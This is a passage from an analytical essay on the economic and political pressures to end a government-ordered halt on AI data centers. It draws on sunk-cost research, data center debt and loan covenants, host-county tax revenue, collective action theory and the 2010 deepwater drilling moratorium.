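Firms often solve the problem by putting both assets under one owner, which is why newspapers tend to own their presses. A state that owned its data centers would have no private owner to bargain with, but the lost $200 million a month would come out of its own budget.

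### The theater tickets

The owners have made no mistake so far. People commit the sunk-cost fallacy when they continue something because of what they have already put into it, even though they would be better off stopping. The best-known field test is in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985). Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets at the Ohio University Theater to pay the normal $15, $13, or $8. The ticket seller told those who paid less that the discount was a promotion. The researchers excluded six people who were buying as couples and collected color-coded stubs at each play to see who used their tickets.

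| Price paid | Buyers | Average tickets used, first five plays | Average tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

Everyone could see the same plays, so the price they had paid should not have affected how many they attended. In the first half of the season, the full-price group used more tickets than either discount group, but in the second half the differences were not statistically significant.

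The result is weaker than its fame suggests. The first-half differences pass the usual significance threshold only in a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The overall analysis found no significant effect of price. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 discount, which is odd if people were responding to the amount they had spent.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, also point out that buyers may take a higher price as a sign of better plays. In their own online experiment, they avoided this problem by telling 1,806 participants the possible prices for entering a dull counting task, then charging each one $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50 at random. Paying $2 more kept people at the task about 1.1 minutes longer, against an average of nearly 14 minutes, and the difference was only marginally statistically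 significant. On YouTube, they varied how long viewers had to wait before skipping an advertisement. Longer waits did not make people watch more of the video overall, partly because more of them left before the video started.

Other tests with real stakes have also produced conflicting results. In the experiment in *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022), people who had made larger initial investments were less likely to continue, although the usual bias appeared when the choices were imaginary. The best evidence that the fallacy affects large companies comes from *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025), which studies takeovers in which the buyer had agreed to pay a fixed number of its own shares. Market movements after the signing changed the final cost by accident. A rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these accidental changes made the buyer 8 to 9 percent less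 likely to sell the acquired business later.

A sunk-cost effect of that size in boardrooms matters, but it is small compared with a restart surplus of $200 million a month. That surplus would lead the owners to press for a restart even if none of them committed the sunk-cost fallacy.

### "Too much spent" and "too long paused"

Politicians use sunk-cost arguments whether or not the fallacy drives their decisions. Arkes and Blumer cite two American senators who in 1981 defended an unfinished canal, the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, by arguing that stopping would waste the money already spent. Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start as many plants as possible before opponents noticed. He thought nobody in their right mind would stop the industry once there was "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". His plan could work even on a perfectly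 rational government, though Arkes and Blumer treat the reasoning as irrational, because a half-built plant costs less to finish than a new one costs to build. The case for going ahead therefore improves as construction proceeds.

During a halt, owners could argue that they have spent too much on chips to leave them idle. Supporters of the halt could answer that the pause has gone on too long to abandon now. Both arguments appeal to past sacrifice. A simple way to test either one is to imagine that the sacrifice had been larger or smaller, with future costs and benefits unchanged, and ask whether the conclusion should change.

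In the chip argument, the $20 billion already spent should not count, as the two campuses show. If the market collapsed, the campus might earn only $40 million a month after a restart. Running it costs $50 million a month, so it should stay off even if AI poses no danger. Someone who accepts the chip argument would restart it anyway to avoid wasting the chips, and lose $10 million a month. The argument is right that the machines exist and computing on them is now cheap. In the original example that is worth $200 million a month, and the government should weigh this sum, together with the benefit to customers, against the danger.

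Suppose a halt idles 40 such campuses, and their owners lose $8 billion a month, or $96 billion over the first 12 months. If researchers then need three more months to finish a method of controlling advanced AI that the government values at $50 billion, the government should continue the halt. As in the 20-month example, it should compare that value only with the remaining cost, which is $24 billion.

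If the researchers instead report in month 12 that the method cannot work, three more months of the same research would achieve nothing, and the government should end the halt unless it has another reason to keep it. The owners have lost $96 billion in both cases, but the right decisions are opposite. The progress made during a year of halting computers can be a good reason to continue if little work remains, but the money lost that year is not.

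Officials may mistake money spent for progress made. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent 90 percent of a $10 million budget developing a plane invisible to radar when a rival brought out a better one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the rest. Of 60 students told that the company had spent nothing yet, only 10 would have put $1 million into the same project. In a follow-up, students whose imaginary company had already invested gave the plane an average 41 percent chance of financial success, while the others gave it 34 percent. A government a year into a halt might similarly overestimate how close the research is to completion, so it would do well to get that estimate from people who had no part in ordering the halt.

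The pause argument concerns lost time as well as lost money, and psychologists once thought people were much less prone to the sunk cost fallacy with time. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated an older set of studies with 821 Americans. In one scenario, about choosing between projects, they found the effect for both time and money, whereas the original study had found it only for money. The choices were again imaginary.

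The two arguments would also be strongest at different times. Owners have spent most of the money on chips before the halt begins, while the sacrifices of the halt accumulate month by month. If people responded to the size of the sunk cost, the fallacy would favor restarting early on and continuing the halt later. But Negrini and colleagues' result suggests that after a costly year, some people would decide they had lost enough, so the fallacy is not a reliable way to hold a halt in place.

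### When past spending is a reason

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that taking sunk costs into account is often rational, because these costs can carry information, affect reputations, or limit what someone can still afford.

Sunk costs are most informative to a government that inherits a halt. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely consider an investor who no longer remembers all the reasons for starting a project. The amount the investor spent is evidence of how promising the project once looked. A new government with poor records could likewise infer that the danger had looked serious, because its predecessor was willing to halt $8 billion of business a month. This inference is only as reliable as the predecessor's judgment, and it adds almost nothing if the predecessor wrote down its reasons.

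Reputation is a better defense of the pause argument. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, describe a manager who buys expensive equipment, soon learns of a cheaper alternative and refuses to switch, saying that he doesn't want to waste the investment. They attribute his refusal to concern for his reputation, since he knows things that others don't and switching might reveal that he had chosen badly. The philosopher Doody goes further and argues that honoring sunk costs can be reasonable for social creatures, who need others to see them as desirable teammates.

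A government has a similar interest in being known to finish what it starts. If it drops one halt halfway, owners will expect it to drop the next one too and prepare accordingly. Avoiding that is a future benefit, so counting it is ordinary forward-looking reasoning. The size of the benefit depends on what others would conclude if the government ended the halt. Giving way to lobbying in the second week might tell them a great deal, even though hardly anyone would have lost anything by then. But they might conclude very little, even after a sacrifice of $96 billion, if the government had announced its conditions for ending the halt in advance and those conditions had been met.

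It also matters whose reputation is at stake. The manager Kanodia and colleagues describe protects his own reputation while his firm keeps overpaying for production. A minister who prolongs a useless halt to avoid admitting an error likewise protects himself at the public's expense. An executive who ordered $20 billion worth of chips may refuse to sell any during the halt, even at a good price, because a sale would show how large the mistake was.

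The limit on what someone can still afford matters most for owners. The two campuses have the same restart surplus, but the owner who spent $20 billion probably has less cash left and more debt than the one who spent $10 billion. In the example, that owner also pays $120 million for each idle month, while the other pays $60 million. With $720 million in cash, the owner of the more expensive campus could wait six months and the other owner could wait a year.

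## Pressure from lenders and shareholders

If an owner runs out of cash during a halt, its lenders gain the right to demand early repayment and eventually to take the machines, so it can't keep waiting. How soon this happens depends on how the owner paid for the data center. By late 2026, much of the money for data centers was borrowed.

### How AI data centers are financed

By October 2026, AI companies, their suppliers and the utilities that serve them had borrowed nearly $850 billion that year, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI industry’s gigantic debts are making investors nervous* (2026). That was roughly four times what the same group borrowed in 2023, and their total debt exceeded $3 trillion. Using a narrower definition, Morgan Stanley counted $466 billion of new AI-related debt through September, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion*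 (2026).

The simplest way to borrow is to issue a company bond, which the whole company has to repay. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta borrowed $214 billion in 2026, up from $83 billion in all of 2025. If their data centers shut down, the companies could still repay holders of their ordinary bonds with income from advertising, retail or software.

A project vehicle is a separate company that owns a site and borrows against it. One such vehicle owns ten data centers in El Paso, Texas. The asset manager BlackRock owns 80 percent of it, and Meta owns 20 percent. The vehicle borrowed $13 billion in August, and Meta agreed to lease the campus for 20 years. The debt stays off Meta's balance sheet, but lenders are counting on Meta's rent. Vehicles of this kind borrowed $79 billion in 2026.

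Neoclouds often borrow against their chips and customer contracts. CoreWeave raised $8.5 billion this way in March, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Chips without a paying customer would be much weaker collateral.

CoreWeave's loans became more expensive between March and August. The March loan carried an interest rate 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars. That margin rose to 4.5 points on a $3.1 billion loan in May, according to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), and CoreWeave announced a margin of 5.5 points on a $2.6 billion loan in August. Part of the increase reflects weaker security, as the March loan had stronger contracts behind it, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave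 on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) presents the August loan as a departure from earlier loans of this type, in which the customer contracts lasted until the debt fell due.

Leases add debt-like obligations. The five biggest cloud companies (the four above and Oracle) have lease liabilities of over $250 billion on their balance sheets and have agreed to a further $1.2 trillion of leases that have not begun. A single campus may have separate debts for its buildings, its chips and its power plant.

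The ten publicly traded neoclouds owe $100 billion, about three times their combined annual revenue, and only two are profitable. Interest takes up a quarter of CoreWeave's revenue even while its machines are running.

### What a halt would do to one loan

Suppose a company borrows $7 billion for a campus at 9 percent a year, to be repaid in 60 equal monthly payments. The terms are illustrative, but CoreWeave's August loan also runs for about five years, and its rate would be 9 percent with the benchmark at 3.5 percent. At 0.75 percent a month, each payment in millions of dollars is

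7,000 × 0.0075 / (1 − 1.0075<sup>−60</sup>) ≈ 145.

The first payment consists of $52.5 million in interest and $93 million in principal. Only the interest is a continuing cost, because repaying principal reduces the debt by the same amount, but the company needs cash for both. Upkeep adds $15 million a month, so the company spends about $160 million a month while earning no income.

A reserve of six months' loan payments holds $872 million, but it lasts only about 5.4 months because it also has to cover upkeep. The company would need another $1.05 billion on top of the reserve to get through a one-year halt, or nearly $3 billion on top of it for a two-year halt.

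Actual reserves can be much smaller. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for the May loan requires the borrower, a subsidiary set up for the purpose, to hold only the next three months' interest and one month's principal. Applied to the $7 billion loan, that rule would require about $248 million, enough for a month and a half of payments.

The company could breach its loan terms before its reserve runs out. Loan contracts contain covenants, which are conditions the borrower must meet. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can, for example, demand early repayment. CoreWeave's subsidiary has to keep its income after operating costs at no less than 1.35 times its debt payments. The test uses income from the previous three months, so even one month without income could cause a breach. If the illustrative campus normally has $220 million a month left after operating costs, its ratio is about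 1.5. After a month with no income and $15 million of upkeep, the ratio would fall to 0.97. To pass the test after that month, the campus would normally have to earn over $300 million a month after costs.

The parent company can fix a missed payment or a breach of the ratio by putting in new money, and the lenders cannot seize anything on those grounds until the deadline for that has passed. It might raise the money by selling shares, but a halt would lower the share price, and if the price halved, the company would have to issue twice as many shares to raise the same sum. Semafor's *Oracle stock falls over US data center funding troubles* (2025) reported that Oracle's shares fell merely because its main backer declined to finance a $10 billion site in Michigan.

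Shareholders will be more willing to pay if they expect an early restart. An owner who expects the machines to restart in month seven might find the cash to cover a few weeks, while one who expects a two-year halt would need nearly $3 billion. The second owner would do better to renegotiate or give up the campus at once. CoreWeave cannot easily abandon its subsidiary, though, because it has guaranteed the loan.

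Under the contract, the borrower could also default without running out of cash. If a customer contract or data center lease is "suspended or enjoined", the borrower has 90 days to replace it with a comparable one. That would be very hard during a worldwide halt, when no customer could use the machines. If the halt order counted as suspending the contracts, the borrower could be in default in month four with its reserve untouched.

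After a default, a large enough group of lenders can demand immediate repayment of the whole loan. If they do so in the first year after signing, the borrower also owes the discounted value of the interest to maturity. The extra charge drops to 2 percent of the principal in the second year and 1 percent in the third. The remedies clause refers to a default "caused by any Credit Party", meaning the borrower's side, so the borrower's lawyers could argue that the clause does not cover a default caused by a government order. The lenders would answer that a missed payment is the borrower's default, regardless of why it ran short of cash.

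The lenders could then seize the chips, but nobody would be allowed to run them during a soft pause. The customer contract, the other part of the lenders' security, would lose its immediate value at the same time.

The pressure to restart would remain after a default because the lenders would then gain the restart surplus, which is $200 million a month for the campus in the earlier example. A large bank or fund might be able to wait longer than the failed owner. Shareholders close to losing everything are less patient, since they have little more to lose from a longer halt and a restart might save the company.

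### Clauses for events outside anyone's control

A force majeure clause excuses a party from a duty, usually temporarily, when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. A change-in-law clause determines who pays if new legislation makes a contract more expensive or impossible to carry out. These clauses only decide who bears the loss from a halt. If the customer is excused from paying, the data center's owner has no income. If the customer must still pay, it pays for machines it cannot use, probably after losing its own income from AI.

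Oracle gave notice of force majeure in September 2026 over Project Jupiter, a large campus under construction in New Mexico, citing possible delays in getting power. Reuters' *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data center project over power delays* quotes a source saying Oracle cannot end the lease under any circumstances. The notice would only postpone when higher rent begins, and Oracle would still cover the debt costs. If both sides accept the force majeure claim, the delay could last three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. The notice did not put the project's $18 billion loan in default, though debt tied to the project was trading below 90 cents on the dollar.

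An arrangement like this would suit a temporary halt, because the landlord would eventually collect the full rent and someone would pay the lenders in the meantime. CoreWeave reached a similar compromise in 2025, when a customer affected by a late data center accepted a new delivery schedule and a later end date. Fortune (2025) reported that the contract kept its full value. But this works less well for machines that already exist, because the customer would spend the added year using older chips.

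Other contracts let customers leave if an unfinished site falls behind schedule. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* describes deals that tenants can cancel after a delay of three months, or of 180 days or more. Anthropic can cancel a $45 billion agreement with the neocloud Nscale if Nscale misses its financing or delivery deadlines, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026). A one-year halt would outlast the delays that Bloomberg describes, so developers could lose their customers before the restart unless the contracts make an exception for government orders.

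The list of defaults in CoreWeave's May contract has no separate entry for a change in law, but it also doesn't excuse a missed payment caused by the government. One of the contract's force majeure clauses covers acts of government, but it protects the banks that administer the loan.

### Owners who can wait

Microsoft would enter a halt in a very different position. In the quarter ending in September 2026, it spent $45 billion on equipment and buildings and still had cash left over, according to Mint. A year of payments and upkeep on the illustrative campus comes to about $1.9 billion. Microsoft would lose a lot of cloud income in a halt, but it could stop ordering chips and use income from its other businesses to pay the interest.

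Mint's *The AI bond bonanza could be a big problem* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the five biggest cloud companies operate data centers with 71 percent of the world's AI compute. In August their bonds maturing in 2035 yielded 5.7 percent on average, a sign that investors thought repayment very likely. Insurance against default by Oracle, the weakest of the five, cost 2.13 percent of the sum insured per year, compared with 0.56 percent for Alphabet.

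The strong companies are exposed to weaker ones, however. Nvidia has offered to cover up to $300 billion of debt if customers who borrowed to buy chips cannot repay it. That is more than two years of Nvidia's free cash flow, which was $127 billion in the year to July 2026. Nvidia can pay if one neocloud fails, but in a halt many borrowers could fail at the same time as Nvidia's own chip sales collapsed.

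The big cloud companies might gain from milder restrictions. According to Mint's November article, a slowdown in data center construction would reduce their spending and let them charge more for the computing they already have. A soft pause, however, would also switch off their existing machines.

### Credit markets in autumn 2026

A halt ordered in late 2026 would have reached the neoclouds at a bad time. The price of one five-year CoreWeave bond fell 16 percent between July and October, raising its yield from 10 to 15 percent. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a more than 60 percent chance of default within five years. By mid-November, a CoreWeave bond issued in September was trading at 67 cents on the dollar, and the company's shares had lost nearly half their value since October 6. At least 18 data center financings had yields of 10 percent or more.

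Other ways of raising money were closing too. The data center companies Firmus and SB Energy pulled or paused plans to list their shares, according to The Business Times' *Market sell-off, rising rates test AI data centre deal boom* (2026). Arkady Volozh, who runs the neocloud Nebius, said some sources of capital were "temporarily closed".

All this happened while the machines were running and demand for rented AI servers still exceeded supply. A company that cannot borrow in such conditions is unlikely to find $1 billion during a halt. But prices have already fallen, so investors have absorbed part of the loss a halt would cause. If a neocloud went bankrupt in month two, its owners would blame the government, though investors had already thought it would probably fail. Anyone judging a halt's damage would need to measure it against prices from before the announcement.

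In November 2026, the United States announced that companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil would need a licence to buy advanced American AI chips. Data centers anywhere that already leased significant computing power to Chinese firms had 90 days to obtain a separate licence. Lenders responded by putting billions of dollars of loans on hold within about a week, The Straits Times reported in *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*.

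Some lenders delayed a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance. One bank dropped a $372 million loan for a data center used by Alibaba, and at least one fund stayed out of a $300 million loan for chips that Tencent would use. Banks that tried to sell loans they already held struggled to find buyers.

Before any machine had stopped, banks were already holding back, mostly on new loans. More than a dozen bankers said they were waiting to learn how the rules would affect borrowers. Their caution adds to the doubts about Buterin's claim that a lock would do developers little harm before anyone used it. It is weaker evidence that lenders would press for an end to a halt, because The Straits Times does not report banks calling in existing loans.

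### How losses become political pressure

Lenders can tell a finance minister that a halt puts people's pensions at risk, because much of the money they lend belongs to ordinary savers. The bond manager Pimco, for example, bought $18 billion of a $27 billion bond for a Meta campus in Louisiana, and parts of it then went to institutional investors such as pension funds and insurers. AI companies lack this argument, since a chief executive who asks for a restart is asking for his company's profits.

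The minister's main fear would be contagion, in which losses on AI debt lead investors to stop lending to other borrowers. Bloomberg reported that damage from the autumn sell-off was already starting to spread to broader credit markets. A government may end the halt without being certain of a crisis, just because nobody can tell which pension funds and insurers would bear the losses. The layers of financing vehicles, leases and guarantees make that hard to find out.

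Lenders who expect a rescue also prepare less for losses. State firms in socialist economies could lose money year after year because they expected the state to cover their losses, so their managers had little reason to control costs. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a "soft budget constraint." If AI lenders expect the government to save them during a halt, they will similarly accept small reserves and large debts, which make a rescue harder to refuse.

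A government that has ordered a halt can rescue the lenders by ending it early, without spending anything. Suppose it has idled 40 campuses, each with a $7 billion loan and a six-month reserve. Keeping up all the payments for a year would take about $42 billion of new money, while letting the borrowers fail would put $280 billion of debt in default. Restarting the machines helps every lender at once and needs no vote on spending. An early restart looks like a free bailout to a finance ministry because the danger from AI does not appear in the budget.

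Investors demand 15 percent to hold CoreWeave's debt, which suggests that they do not expect the government to save neoclouds from ordinary failure. They might well expect more help if the government's own order had caused the failure. If the government promised in advance to pay owners a limited amount, investors could expect a known sum instead of open-ended support.

Owners can also go to court. In May 2026, the commissioners of Hill County, Texas, voted 3–2 to stop new data center construction in rural parts of the county for up to a year. On May 27 the developer RCM Hill sued for $100 million. It had contracts to buy more than 800 acres and said the moratorium endangered its application for a grid connection. On June 4 the commissioners voted unanimously to repeal the pause and replaced it with a checklist of requirements for developers (Goldenstein 2026, *Texas county rescinds data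 center moratorium after lawsuit*).

In part of the suit, the developer sought compensation for a taking. The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and courts sometimes apply this to rules that destroy a property's value but leave it in the owner's hands. The developer also argued that a Texas county has no power to impose such a moratorium. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), a law firm's analysis, treats whether counties have that power as a central question in Texas and says the quick repeal appears to support the developer's position.

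The county backed down eight days after the suit, before any court had ruled. A lawsuit can end a pause by making it risky to defend. But Hill County is a small example with an unusual legal weakness, and its moratorium halted construction rather than the operation of machines. The county's chief official, Shane Brassell, still called the moratorium a success because some of the less honest developers had left and the county had gained time to write the checklist.

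A national government acting under a clear law would have a stronger legal defense. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts can still stop a national measure if its justification is weak, as one did with the first 2010 halt on deepwater drilling. Owners of running data centers could also show larger and more certain losses than a company that had only contracted to buy land. Foreign investors may also be able to bring claims under investment treaties, which K&L Gates notes can offer them better protection than domestic law.

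### Why lenders might accept a pause

A default gives lenders the right to seize the machines, but they don't have to use it. In a standstill, they agree not to act against the borrower for a time and to postpone some of what it owes. CoreWeave's lenders granted milder relief on December 31, 2025, when they reduced the amount of cash the company had to hold in some months of 2026 and delayed the first test of its coverage ratio on one loan. Reuters' *CoreWeave Amends Credit Agreement to Ease Liquidity and Covenant Terms* (2026) links the changes to the company's delivery schedule. Those lenders could expect the machines to start earning soon, but lenders during a halt could not.

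Postponing principal on the $7 billion loan would cut the company's monthly spending from $160 million to $67.5 million. The company would still pay $52.5 million in interest and $15 million in upkeep each month.

| Reserve at the start | Lasts with full payments | Lasts if principal is postponed from the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' payments ($872 million) | 5.4 months | 12.9 months |
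| Reserve under CoreWeave's rule ($248 million) | 1.5 months | 3.7 months |

With the larger reserve, the company gets through a one-year halt without new money, and the lenders receive all their interest. But the lenders would have to agree quickly, because if the company makes full payments for the first three months while they negotiate, the reserve runs out after about nine months.

Lenders would also consider what their collateral will be worth when the halt ends. CoreWeave's May contract sets borrowing at about 71 percent of equipment spending and treats the equipment as losing its value evenly over six years. On those terms, $9.8 billion of new equipment would back $7 billion of debt. The equipment would be worth $8.2 billion on paper after a one-year halt, still more than the loan, but only $6.5 billion after two years, less than the loan. The market price of chips could fall faster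 than this, but the calculation suggests that lenders could accept a one-year halt much more easily than a two-year one.

Lenders can only make this calculation if they know when the halt will end. If it will last exactly one year, a lender can postpone principal payments and wait, but a lender who thinks it could last anywhere from three months to three years has more reason to demand its money before others do. The November loan freeze fits this reasoning, since the bankers were waiting for answers about the rules. Ben Kostrzewa, a trade lawyer, thought it "could be a good pause" to review projects in an overheated market. But he was talking about a delay to new deals, and no lender has had to say whether it would accept a year without income from finished data centers.

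Some lenders already want less exposure to AI. A large European bank told Bloomberg that it was close to its lending limit for the sector, and some insurers had reached theirs. Carlyle, an investment firm, had turned down several recent deals. Each refusal means one less loan that a later halt could put in default. These lenders might not mind a pause in construction, but they would still want their existing loans repaid.

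Getting every lender to join may be the hardest part of a standstill. Thirteen banks and securities firms helped arrange CoreWeave's May loan, and they can sell their parts of it to others. The building, the chips and the power supply may each have different lenders. Under the May contract, the borrower is also in default on this loan if lenders call in certain other debts of more than $35 million. One small creditor who refuses to wait could therefore undo an agreement among the large ones. A government could prevent this by ordering a standstill by law on the first day of the halt, but that would impose losses on the lenders as well as the owners.

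## Pressure from host regions and their workers

Lenders can agree to wait for their money, but a county that pays its teachers out of data center taxes has to balance its budget every year. The people who live and work near data centers also have far more votes than owners and lenders do. How hard they would push for a restart depends on what they would lose, how soon, and how well they can organize.

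### Olson's argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why some small groups lobby effectively while much larger ones hardly lobby at all. A change of policy helps everyone in a group, including members who did nothing to bring it about, so each member would rather leave the work to others. Olson also showed that a member will act anyway if they would profit even after paying the whole cost alone. This happens when F > C/V, where F is the fraction of the group's gain that goes to that member, C is the cost of obtaining the gain and V is the group's total gain.

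The owners of the 40 idle campuses in the earlier example lose $8 billion a month. If a $50 million lobbying campaign has a one-in-ten chance of bringing the restart forward by a month, it is worth $800 million to the owners as a group, so C/V is 6.25 percent. A company with three of the campuses would get 7.5 percent of the gain, which is more than C/V, so it would pay for the whole campaign by itself if it had to.

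Suppose the same month of the halt is worth $16 billion to the public, spread over 130 million households. That is twice what the owners lose, but only $123 per household. A rival campaign with the same odds would be worth about $12 to each household, so none would spend $50 million to run one. The owners' campaign would go ahead unopposed, even though the country would be worse off if it succeeded.

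Olson thought large groups could organize if they gave members something outsiders don't get. A trade union, for example, offers help with wages and jobs, and once it exists it can also lobby. A county government has even less trouble organizing, because it can pay for lawyers and lobbyists with taxes. Host regions would therefore have done most of their organizing before a halt began.

The argument is weaker for elections, because voting takes little effort. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that a skilled politician can rally a scattered majority, often after a scandal or disaster. Neighbors of a noisy building are also a small group with a lot at stake, so Olson's reasoning can apply to them too.

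In ITPro's *The great data center backlash threatens to disrupt the future*, energy consultant Arif Gasilov says that higher electricity bills reach everyone, while the taxes go to one local government and the jobs to local electricians. He thinks this spread of the costs turned so many people against data centers. In 2026 the electricians often lost to opponents of data centers, although Olson would expect them to win.

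### What a host region would lose

Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, has about 250 data centers built or under construction. They provide 45 percent of the county's local taxes in the 2027 budget year and 69 percent of the growth in those taxes, according to *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), a summary of county figures by the civic group Loudoun Coalition. Other estimates of the share range from 38 to 50 percent, partly because they use different totals. Data center taxes come to about $1.3 billion a year, or close to $3,000 for each of the county's roughly 450,000 residents.

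Homeowners have benefited from lower property tax rates. Rizer (2025), Loudoun County's economic development director, reported that the county's rate fell from $1.285 per $100 of value in the 2012 budget year to $0.805 in 2026. On a house assessed at $800,000, the difference is $3,840 a year.

A soft pause would not take this money away at once, because property taxes depend on what the machines are worth, whether or not they run. Loudoun taxes data center equipment at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value. In an illustrative case, assessors value a machine at 50 percent of its purchase price in its first year, then 40, 30, 20 and finally 10 percent, and owners normally replace a fifth of their machines each year. If owners stopped buying during a halt, equipment tax revenue would fall by 27 percent after one year and 47 percent after two.

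Loudoun County has already had a mild version of this problem. It once overestimated its revenue because data center owners upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, mostly due to delays in getting power, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. Officials then considered setting aside more than $70 million, less than three weeks of data center revenue, to cover such shortfalls.

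A county like Loudoun might get through the first months of a halt with its budget nearly intact. The owners of its data centers would be in trouble long before the county was. The county's losses would mount in the second year, or sooner if owners went bankrupt and stopped paying taxes or if they persuaded assessors that chips nobody is allowed to run are worth very little. Places that tax sales or profits would also lose revenue sooner.

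Workers' losses depend on whether construction continues, because a finished data center employs few people and building one takes far more. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Oracle's representatives have promised 1,000 long-term jobs at the large campus in Abilene, Texas, while the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run it at about 100. When Loudoun County debated a pause on new projects, more than 1,000 members of an electricians' union were worried about their jobs, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County supervisors advance 12-month data center moratorium*.

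Owners who expected an early restart might keep buying chips and might also keep building data centers, so the electricians would keep working. If the government convinced the owners that the halt would last two years, they would stop building and local workers would lose their jobs.

Towns will also fight for data centers they don't have yet. Sulphur Springs, Texas, expects at least $100 million a year in taxes from a proposed campus, nearly three times its annual budget. A former mining company had given the town the land on condition that nobody use it for energy generation, but the campus would have its own power plant. The town sued the company's owner, Vistra, to escape the condition, and the state's attorney general backed the town, according to Heatmap's *An Energy Developer Is Fighting a Data Center in Texas*. Towns that already rely on data center taxes would presumably do at least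 as much to protect them.

### The deepwater drilling moratorium of 2010

The United States has imposed an emergency halt on an industry with expensive machines and towns that depended on it. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and started an oil spill that lasted 87 days. At the end of May, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. The order idled 33 rigs, which often cost around $500,000 a day to lease. Wells already producing oil continued to operate, so the industry lost future output but kept most of its income.

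Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply boats to the rigs, sued with other local firms to stop the moratorium. Judge Martin Feldman blocked it on June 22. He found that the department had not explained why the failure of one rig made all the others dangerous. The department had also implied that outside engineers supported the halt. They had reviewed only the department's safety recommendations, and several publicly objected.

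On July 12, the department issued a second order, which had a longer justification and defined the drilling it covered by type of equipment instead of water depth. It was to run until November 30, but the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, could end it sooner if he found that drilling could resume safely. He wanted progress on drilling safety, the containment of leaking wells and the capacity to respond to spills. Salazar lifted the moratorium on October 12, 49 days early.

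#### The jobs

Forecasts of job losses varied widely. In a study for an industry-backed group, Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University, estimated that the Gulf states would lose more than 8,000 jobs. Louisiana officials warned that their state could lose up to 20,000. The Interior Department internally estimated a loss of about 23,000, including jobs at suppliers and in the shops where rig workers spend their wages.

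*Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium on the Gulf Coast Economy* (2010), published by federal agencies in September, put the temporary loss at 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. Only about 2,000 of these were on the rigs. Many rig owners had kept their skilled crews and used the time for repairs. They could expect to need those crews again within months, so the halt's short length and set end date probably saved jobs.

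Joseph Aldy (2014) later compared employment across the Gulf Coast in *The Labor Market Effects of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Oil Drilling Moratorium* and found that employment and wages in Louisiana's oil-dependent parishes had risen on balance. Aldy had advised the White House on energy in 2010, so he was not disinterested. His result also combines the effects of the moratorium with those of BP's cleanup spending, which employed tens of thousands of people. It does not show that the moratorium alone was harmless, but those parishes did not experience mass unemployment.

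Demand for aid was low too. BP put $100 million into a fund for rig workers who lost their jobs because of the moratorium, and the first round drew only a few hundred applications. Some eligible workers may not have known about the money, and the fund initially excluded people who worked for suppliers. Still, the political fight in 2010 was about predicted losses, which were larger than any found afterwards.

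#### Pressure or progress?

The government faced intense pressure to lift the moratorium. In July, more than 10,000 people filled an arena in Lafayette, Louisiana, for a "Rally for Economic Survival". On September 23, Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana, a member of President Obama's own party, blocked his nominee for budget director over the moratorium. Senate custom lets one member hold up a nomination, so a region with little national influence can stop something the president needs. Salazar lifted the moratorium less than three weeks after Landrieu blocked the nominee, and three weeks before the congressional elections.

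The official explanation was that new safety rules were ready. The department had announced drilling and workplace safety rules on September 30, and its head of offshore regulation, Michael Bromwich, had delivered his safety report at the start of October, a month ahead of schedule. BP's well was permanently sealed by then, which freed people and equipment to respond to another spill. Salazar had set out his conditions for lifting the ban in July, before Landrieu blocked a nomination.

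One of those conditions looks doubtful, though, because the industry's first new systems for containing a leaking deepwater well became available only in February 2011. On February 28, the department issued Noble Energy its first permit for the kind of drilling it had banned. Earlier that month, Judge Feldman had ordered officials to decide on several stalled applications, so they were also under legal pressure.

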